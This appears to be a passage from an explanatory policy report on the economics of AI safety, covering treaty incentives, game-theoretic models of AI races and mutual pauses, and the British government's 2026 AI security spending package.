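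The free-riding problem in the four-country example applies mainly to goods in the middle row. With a best-effort good, the small country's contribution may not be needed. With a weakest-link good, a country that does less than the others also lowers its own protection, so it has some reason to keep up unless it expects to gain an advantage over them by doing less.

### Agreements without a world government

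No authority can force a state to pay its share. Barrett therefore asked which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that members prefer to stay and comply while outsiders do not prefer to join. In 1994 he showed that, in his model, such a treaty can attract many members only when cooperating is little better than acting separately. In the four-country example, likewise, a partial agreement survives only in the version with small gains. Barrett later looked for treaty terms that change these incentives.

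One such term is a penalty for outsiders. In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed climate clubs, whose members would agree on a carbon price and put a tariff on imports from countries that stayed out. In his simulations, stable coalitions cut emissions very little without penalties, but small tariffs could hold together a large group that cut them substantially.

Several proposals apply this idea to AI. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict imports of AI from countries that an international body has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that fail aviation standards. They could also make access to computing power or advanced models depend on membership. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify states, and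 a state could keep its certificate only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states.

The penalty has to outweigh what a country gains by staying out of the club. In the four-country example, that gain is about 9% of income on Jones's accounting, far more than any plausible tariff would cost. When the payments count in full, it is about 0.6%. For budgets near 0.01% of GDP, a country that stays out gains at most the contribution it saves, so a very mild penalty would be enough. Ho and colleagues note that a club of like-minded countries reaches decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit others later.

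Unlike the plain transfers in Warr's theorem, a matching grant can raise total spending, because the recipient gets the money only if it spends more itself. This lowers the price of safety for the recipient. Shulman and Thornley cautiously estimate that a dollar of British spending brings Britons about 26 cents of benefit. If partners add $3 for every British dollar, that dollar brings Britons about $1.04, so Britain has reason to spend it, and the partners get $4 of safety spending for their $3.

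In the four-country example, matching can produce the best joint outcome. If every extra dollar from one country brings an extra dollar from each of the other three, each government wants to spend 9.5% of GDP. The matching money must be new, however. If the partners would have spent it anyway, a dollar of British spending buys only 26 cents of benefit, as before. Paying in yearly instalments reduces the danger of default, since a partner can stop as soon as another fails to pay.

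### Joint funds and laboratories

The simplest joint institution is a shared research fund, and the British-led Alignment Project is a small working example. Ho and colleagues propose something much larger, an AI Safety Project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. Countries would contribute to it collectively, and it would have its own engineers and computing power, recruit leading researchers, and negotiate access to the most advanced models. It would publish its safety findings for everyone, but members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give states some reason to join even though the safety findings are free.

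They also see reasons to doubt the idea of a central laboratory. It would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they may do better work. Companies may also refuse to share models that visitors could copy. Joint appointments and restricted access would help with some research. Studying a model's inner structure requires fuller access, but researchers can often use an older model that its developer guards less closely.

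Other proposals combine a laboratory with a ban on private competitors. Scholefield and colleagues review Tolga Bilge's proposal for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would research alignment and do all AI development above 10²³ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a multinational consortium with the sole right to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Both thresholds are lower than the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, by factors of 100 and 10 respectively.

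Ten countries can fund alignment research and benefit from it even if other countries ignore them. An exclusive laboratory, however, protects its members only if nobody outside it builds the same systems, so it needs the cooperation of every state that could build them.

### How long a pause can hold

An agreement on restraint therefore has to make secret cheating unattractive, which is difficult when rivals distrust each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research. If the follower broke the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because it learns much by copying, and copying yields less as the gap closes.

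The danger grows during the pause even if both sides comply. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it advances. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

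Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but cheap enough that both countries would rather pay for it than race. Gan shows that cooperation can hold when, for each country,

ξ ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ η.

The left side is the monitoring needed, and the right side is the most the country will pay for. The time available for a response is w, and η is the cost of monitoring that would detect a cheat once a month on average. C, R and T are the values to the country of cooperation, an open race and successful cheating. The temptation to cheat, ξ, is the natural logarithm of (T − R) ÷ (C − R).

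In Gan's example C is 2.5, T is 3.2, R is 1 and η is 27. The temptation is then 0.383, and cooperation needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research under inspection | 25.5 |
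| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind | Never |

Public spending on the matched safety research lowers the risk directly and makes the agreement worth more to both sides, so they will keep paying for monitoring longer. Spending on cheaper inspection methods extends the baseline pause by about a year. Some activities may be harder to inspect than others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments that do not trust one another to enforce research restrictions could check compliance with them under an agreement that also controls chips.

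Gan's dates are illustrative, since no evidence establishes how much governments value survival or control, and they also depend on the assumed danger. The paper's own simulation of AI development puts the risk at 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. When Gan uses these figures in the game, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. It cannot hold earlier because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart. Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed about 68% of the time. Even when the condition for cooperation holds, both countries may still race, since each will race if it expects the other to.

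### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

Many political scientists doubt that agreements can include most countries and also demand much of them. Negotiators bring in reluctant states by weakening the obligations. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of their treaty commitments partly because the treaties require little more than what the states would have done anyway. On this view, a worldwide AI agreement would produce statements of principle, and a demanding one would have few members.

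Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off comes largely from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. If obligations can differ, a treaty can admit a reluctant state without requiring less of the others. A rich country could pay a larger share of safety spending while a poor one accepts inspection. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend a framework convention, which starts with general duties and adds specific protocols later. They concede that it could become too broad, and advise listing the protocols and a timetable at the start.

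Another reply is that an agreement on AI may need to include only a few countries at first, because few can build the most advanced systems. The campaign group PauseAI gives priority to the United States and China, followed by the EU. This reply weakens as computing costs fall and more states become able to break the rules. Some researchers discussed by Scholefield and colleagues doubt that even this first step is feasible soon, because the great powers are competing and take different approaches to regulation. They would rather strengthen existing standards bodies and voluntary agreements.

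The objection is much weaker against joint research. A small group of countries can fund a safety method generously and let everyone use it, and the method works just as well if other countries never join. By contrast, a broad but weak agreement on restraint may leave out the commitments that would have prevented a catastrophe.

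## Models of rivalry: the risk that another state comes to dominate AI

The calculations so far include only a country's losses from the catastrophe itself. Governments of countries that build advanced AI also fear that a rival state will get the technology first and gain decisive military or economic power over them. A safety measure that slows a country's own developers can lower the risk of catastrophe while raising the risk of domination by a rival.

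### Counting both losses

Under national standing, a policy passes if

(fall in probability of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe) − (rise in probability of rival dominance × loss from dominance) − cost > 0.

Both losses are those suffered by the country's own population. The reduction in the probability of catastrophe must be net of the rival's reaction, because a rival's AI could also cause the catastrophe.

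Suppose a policy cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but raises the risk of rival dominance by 5 points. Leaving aside the policy's cost, it passes only if dominance would be less than one-fifth as bad as catastrophe. At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, so the loss from dominance would have to be less than $680 trillion, or $2 million per person. Roughly, the policy passes if the average American would rather live under the rival's dominance than face a 20% chance of dying in a catastrophe.

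A purely economic defeat would probably cost Americans less than the $2 million threshold per person. Losing a quarter of their income forever would have a present value of about $760,000 each at a discount rate of 3%. To put the loss at $2 million, an official has to believe that the rival would also threaten Americans' lives or political freedom. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes such a fear in Washington and Beijing, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, might find a way to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal.

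The importance of a lead in AI depends largely on how long it lasts. RAND has a framework for judging when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. Governments that misjudge how long a lead will last may overreact to one that soon fades, or overlook the conditions that let an early advantage persist.

Most safety research and testing leaves developers free to advance at the same speed, so it does not clearly make a rival more likely to dominate AI. A pause or a cap on computing power does slow developers. However, published methods for making AI reliable may also improve a rival's products and weapons. Preventing a catastrophe also slightly raises the risk of dominance, because a rival could come to dominate in the futures where catastrophe is avoided. If that would happen in 30% of the futures without a catastrophe, each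 percentage point of catastrophe risk removed adds 0.3 points to the risk of dominance. If dominance is one-fifth as bad as catastrophe, this offsets 6% of the benefit.

### Safety work without delay

A country might be able to lower the risk of catastrophe without slowing its AI progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. When a regulator moves some of the customers' share into safety research, every new capability still arrives on its original date, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder version of the scenario. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the dangerous period, or about two months' worth.

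These figures describe one conditional scenario, with the following assumptions:

- AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, while computing power doubles every six months.
- The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.
- At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a judgement that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, or 25%.
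- A 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% to 40%, or the 25% to 10%.
- Safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage and never goes out of date.
- The danger ends when AI reaches the final stage.
- The regulator can see how the company uses its computers and can enforce the division.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about the pause, because Gan uses it to set how productive safety research is. Extra computing power has sharply diminishing returns in the model. Half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and tripling the share for safety speeds up learning by only about 36%. The risk still falls a lot because the assumed productivity is high. If the real effect were a thousand times smaller than in the 75% case, it would be worth about $0.8 trillion to Americans, but the model doesn't include a dollar value for the lost services.

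Gan also takes the amount of computing power as given. But a company that serves fewer customers earns less and may buy fewer chips later, which would slow it after all. Long-term contracts for computing power delay this effect, and a government could avoid most of it by paying for the extra safety computing.

In the model, a modest slowdown also causes less delay than one might expect. If the company halves the share it gives to capability research, the final stage arrives only 4.1 months later, because the company reaches the later stages with more computers. Gan assumes in this scenario that a rival needs about a year to catch up. A country with that lead could accept a four-month delay and stay ahead, but the same delay could decide a close race. However, slowing down as well gains little in this scenario, since the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk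 by less than one further percentage point.

### Numbers, enmity and information

The oldest of the formal race models is about how rivals react to each other, a problem that doesn't arise with a single regulated company. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0.

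Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. A rival's victory is *e* times as bad as a disaster when both are compared with winning, so *e* is the same ratio as in the two-loss test. The policy in the example above passes the test only if enmity is below 0.2.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

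s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both make everyone less careful. A higher μ makes them more careful, because ability then matters more than recklessness.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, the widest possible gap in ability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

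| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity never lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when enmity is low and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals', because a team that knows its position may learn that it must take risks to win.

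### Newer models of companies that race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, all of them race even though each expects the arrival of AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a company may as well try to win, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

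The critical number also affects what governments should subsidise. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A public project that put safety before speed could help directly and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much faster companies go because they are racing. Three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, chosen to give the three the best joint result, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1%. The 18 months are an assumption, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose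 that speed. The model attributes the difference in risk to the prize for finishing ahead of the others and to each company ignoring the danger it creates for everyone else. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%.

Safety work alone reduces the risk much less in this scenario. If every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety but could still choose its speed, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. A country that slowed down by itself, however, would not get the 4.1% result. If its companies took 69 months and a rival was only a year behind, the rival would overtake them and create much of the danger that the slowdown was meant to prevent. The policy would then do worse on both parts of the two-loss test, because catastrophe risk would fall by less and the risk of dominance would rise by more.

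In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that observe and respond to each other over time, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The maximum speed of development is 1, and a safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a slower speed *g*. When the more advanced company is beyond the threshold, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

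In the simplest case the risk has the same value, λ, everywhere beyond the threshold. What the companies do then depends on two cutoffs:

| Risk | Possible outcomes | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race | Below 0.5 |
| λ between the cutoffs | Both race, or both keep to the pace of safety | 0.5 to 1 |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Both can keep to the pace of safety, and racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium | Above 1 |

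The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both companies would get if both raced. When the risk exceeds it, both prefer to slow down together, but each still needs to expect the other to do so. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, so only a risk above the higher cutoff makes it slow down alone. Even then, if AI is already far beyond the safety threshold, the leader may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

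For a government, the most useful part of the model is *g*, the speed of safety progress. If public research raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs would halve, to 0.25 and 0.5. Restraint would then become possible at a risk of 0.4, where previously the companies could only race. Safety spending could therefore reduce the danger directly and also make it easier for rivals to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh take *g* as given, so they don't estimate what raising it would cost.

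### Where the race models disagree

The most practical disagreement is over whether rivals should know about each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can respond to a rival that breaks an understanding, and the sooner it sees the breach, the sooner it can respond. Public money for monitoring is therefore more likely to help when the rivals already have an agreement to monitor. Without one, publishing who is ahead could make them less careful.

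The models also differ about hostility. Enmity raises the danger in the 2013 model. In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest case, a higher β, which means that each company's progress hurts the other more, lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. The companies then gain less by racing together, so mutual restraint becomes possible at a lower risk. But β measures lost profits, and a government that fears conquest may respond differently.

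In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of disaster can stop a race by itself if the risk is high enough. The danger comes only from whichever company is ahead, so a leader that pauses makes itself safer for a while. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a crowded race in which a company that drops out is still exposed to everyone else's mistakes, so the danger doesn't deter it from racing. Two states far ahead of all others are closer to the first case, but the second becomes more realistic as more states become able to build dangerous systems.

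A country considering a slowdown on its own would also want to know whether others would follow. According to UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown, and that their response depends on how the race rewards speed. No race of this kind has ever finished, so neither prediction can be tested against past races. An official applying the two-loss test should not count on rivals fully matching a slowdown.

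### The case for winning

Those who put winning first usually argue that in practice only one side would slow down. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty were "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a delay of months could leave them behind for good, and that either side could then break out of an agreement too easily. That year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a route to superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) with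 over $53 billion in investment.

The race models give this position some support. When all teams know each other's ability in the 2013 model, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.25 takes half of all possible precautions, and a team with a lead of 0.5 takes all of them. Protecting a lead, for example by preventing the theft of AI models, can therefore make the world safer. But the teams in the model cannot pay to widen their lead. If a government tried this and its rival matched the effort, both would spend more and the gap would stay the same.

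Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premises of the case for racing and draw the opposite conclusion. A race to superintelligence makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage and states understand this in advance. If so, they argue, the race could ruin even the winner in three ways:

- A nuclear-armed rival about to lose its deterrent has good reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project is complete, which could start a great-power war.
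- AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden improvement is also when people are most likely to lose control.
- Whoever controls an AI that can defeat foreign armies also gains enormous power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive.

Supporters of racing who compare a safe victory with a defeat therefore leave out the risk of catastrophe that racing adds. The first term of the two-loss test should include that risk, and a full appraisal should also subtract the risk of war and the harm to the country's own political system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would divert time and money from safety research. Racing could also lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

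The argument works best against people who expect AI to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman note that mainstream American policy aims for a general technological lead over China, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. If AI shifts the balance of power only gradually, a race is less likely to provoke an attack, but winning it is also worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the same point about the value of winning in *Against racing to AGI*, where they argue that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits to the winner, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives.

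### When a state prefers to keep a pause

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, this is true only if the risk of catastrophe is low. Suppose both sides have paused and one considers breaking the pause. It would gain W if its AI worked safely and lose D in a catastrophe, which has probability *p*. It prefers to keep the pause if

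p > W ÷ (W + D).

The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

This formula leaves out the loss from a rival's victory because the rival is not building anything during a mutual pause. Fear of dominance therefore gives a state reason not to pause alone, but not to break a pause that its rival is keeping. That fear still makes a state reluctant to trust its rival, which verification has to address. One reader objected that some leaders may value victory as much as they fear catastrophe, for example if they expect AI to let them live far longer. For such a leader, the threshold rises to 50%.

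*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in ability between two states and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Four situations can arise. If catastrophe is bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does, and if it matters too little, both race. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the weaker state keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

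The second national loss is most serious in that last situation, since the leader's caution gives the rival an opening. In the model, pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller and when there is moderate uncertainty about who could win. The preprint argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible as fear of AI grows, but concedes that the room for one currently looks limited. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely.

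### Deterrence by sabotage

Dominance would be less of a worry if rival states could prevent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that major powers may soon deter one another much as nuclear powers do. Each could sabotage a rival's AI project, for instance by cyberattack, if it seemed likely to upset the balance of power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and say they are describing a situation that may arise, not advocating attacks. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AGI because it could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation.

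If such deterrence worked, a slowdown at home would do little to raise the risk of rival dominance, because the country could still stop a rival that came too close. The second term of the test would then be small, so more safety measures would pass. Katzke and Futerman see the same threat as a path to war. A state might be more willing to launch a cyberattack or a conventional strike if it thought it could contain the conflict and avoid nuclear retaliation. Deterrence also depends on detecting the other side's project in time, and it offers little protection against an accident in a project that looks too small or ordinary to attack.

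### What Washington and Beijing have done

Ferguson (2026) observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was little sign of an arms control agreement on AI as of June 2026. He described two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. Both governments have acknowledged some of the danger. President Xi Jinping has spoken of "loss of control" risks from AI, although *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cautions that outsiders cannot easily tell what such remarks mean.

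After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel slows neither country's developers, so it can pass the two-loss test even if it prevents very few accidents. A dialogue could also help if both sides would accept a joint pause but neither trusts the other to keep it.

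Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that other American AI leaders voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits.

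On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model of racing companies, the accord could lower the risk by improving safety work, but it would not slow the race because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster. This benefits the US government because American companies give up none of their lead over China. In the same model, however, a common speed limit lowers the risk far more than extra safety work does. The United States could not safely impose such a limit without China.

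## Spending programmes: which benefits stay at home

Some safety spending protects the country that pays for it, whatever its rivals do. A government can repair the software in its own hospitals or store vaccines for its own population, and people in other countries benefit little from either. Other spending helps everyone. If British researchers publish a method for keeping AI systems under control, a company in California or Hangzhou can use it the same day.

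A state sometimes gains nothing by withholding a benefit it could keep for itself. Britain could keep a method for controlling AI secret, but foreign companies build most of the models that need it, so secrecy would leave Britons exposed to accidents involving those models. By contrast, a dose of vaccine protects the person who receives it wherever the virus came from, so a state short of doses has good reason to keep the ones it has.

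### Six kinds of spending

| Kind of spending | Who gains protection | Against what | What the payer could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | Everyone, if the leading developers use it | Mainly loss of control | Results, until publication |
| Testing of frontier models before release | Everyone, if developers fix the faults | Misuse and loss of control | Detailed findings and test methods |
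| Confidential threat findings shared among allies | Members of the group | Mainly misuse and hostile states | Almost everything |
| Hardening of national networks | Residents and local companies | Cyberattacks by people or AI agents | Repairs to its own systems |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | Residents first, then others | Natural and engineered pandemics | Data, drugs and vaccine doses |
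| Emergency planning | Residents | Disasters that leave a working government | Staff and supplies |

Testing is the hardest of these to classify. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute finds that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and the company fixes the model, people in every country are safer even if the findings stay secret. The only benefit the British government keeps to itself is the early warning, which gives it some time to prepare its defences.

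A state that pays to test AI models may not control access to them. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the restriction as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. While it lasted, Britain was paying for an institute that could not do part of its main job. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

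Economists call confidential findings a club good, because members can share them without loss and still exclude everyone else. In November 2024 Britain announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million of initial public money. According to Security Matters, it planned to work first with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Such a club can punish free-riding. If five members each find and share 20 software flaws a year, each learns about 80 more. The others can withhold those 80 from a member that stops contributing, but nobody can withhold a published paper from readers who contribute nothing.

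The British government expects that serious incidents involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies its response systems were built for, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. Other countries can copy a good response plan at almost no cost to Britain, but they cannot use Britain's response team while it is busy at home.

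### What a state loses by sharing

Blomquist and colleagues find public goods in AI safety at the technical, scientific and institutional levels. Countries can share evaluation tools and safety protocols without using them up, though someone has to maintain them. Scientific understanding becomes more valuable as more people contribute to it, but the expertise to apply it is concentrated in a few places. Governments can also copy one another's safety practices and incident procedures.

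International statements differ on what counts as the public good. Blomquist and colleagues note that the 2024 Venice statement names safety protocols and verification, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same month names scientific understanding. A report by Chinese scholars emphasises the ability to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body includes all of these as well as the infrastructure that poorer countries need to develop AI. A finance ministry would face very different bills under these definitions, because sharing a scientific assessment costs little, while a country that shares computing power has less left for its own use.

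Blomquist and colleagues observe that safety measures sometimes make AI more capable and may need advanced AI to work. States may therefore keep these measures private to protect a technological lead, even when sharing them would make AI safer for everyone.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) assesses each area of research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that two areas may be suitable for cooperation between rival states: research into ways of verifying what others are doing with AI, and shared protocols.

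Secrecy defeats the purpose of verification, because a device that proves a data centre is keeping to an agreement is of little use unless the rival trusts it too, and a rival is unlikely to trust a device it cannot examine. A government can reasonably publish this work but restrict detailed results from tests for dangerous abilities, since a description of how a model helped design a pathogen would also help an attacker. Narayan has suggested that Britain could use its experience in semiconductor design to develop AI verification, Infosecurity Magazine reports, although none of the main security items in the country's autumn package mentions verification.

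### The British package of autumn 2026

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget of 28 October, sets out the following security spending:

| Item | Amount | Share | What it pays for | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | 24% | AI that detects and tracks biological threats | British residents |
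| Other biosecurity | £65m | 16% | Surveillance and medical countermeasures | British residents |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | 29% | Model tests, research and technical standards | People everywhere |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | 17% | AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy | British networks |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | 14% | AI agents that defend networks | British networks |
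| Total | £415m | 100% | | |

*Budget Bytes* (2026), published by the industry association techUK after the Budget, lists the same amounts. The items whose first beneficiaries are at home add up to £295 million, or 71% of the total.

Other Budget items would raise that share. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £154 million to strengthen cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. It is unclear whether the £154 million includes the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield. If it does, defences at home receive 75% of the larger total; if not, 80%.

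Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's contribution. This makes the laboratory better value for British taxpayers, but the credits are probably worth less than their stated value, since the companies set the price. The laboratory will also depend on continued access to American models, which Britain's testers temporarily lost in September.

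The part of the package that mostly helps foreigners could still pass the national test. At the British value of £2 million per life, and without discounting, the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute breaks even if it saves 60 British lives on average. That means lowering each resident's risk of death by about 1 in 1.15 million, which is 1/11,500 of a 1% risk. To break even, the £295 million for defences has to save about 148 lives, which means lowering each resident's risk by about 1 in 468,000.

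### Benefits that cross the border anyway

The 71% is based on where help arrives first, but some of that help also benefits people elsewhere. The Straits Times reports that on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Paul reports in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* that the problem took 32 government services offline in Britain, and that experts from the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws.

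A repair to PHP itself protects every website that installs it, in any country, whereas the benefit of repairing a program that only one British ministry uses stays in Britain. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. How much this helped other countries depends on how many of the weaknesses were in software also used abroad.

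A government that finds a flaw in shared software could hide it and use it for spying, but its own networks would then remain open to anyone else who found it. As AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, rivals will probably find a hidden one sooner, which gives even a selfish government more reason to publish a fix.

Disease surveillance also benefits both the country that funds it and other countries. If a British hospital detects a new virus, a prompt warning helps France too. Britain also needs warnings from abroad, because the next outbreak may start anywhere, and it has a weaker claim to foreign data if it withholds its own. A government that shares everything still gains something at home, since its own hospitals can act on the data first.

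Vaccines are easier to keep at home, at least during a shortage. In the year to July 2026 Britain opened a Moderna plant at Harwell that makes mRNA vaccines, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report July 2025 July 2026*. Domestic production protects residents if another country bans exports. Once residents have had their doses, the plant can supply foreigners at little or no risk to residents, and fewer infections abroad also mean fewer travellers bring the disease back.

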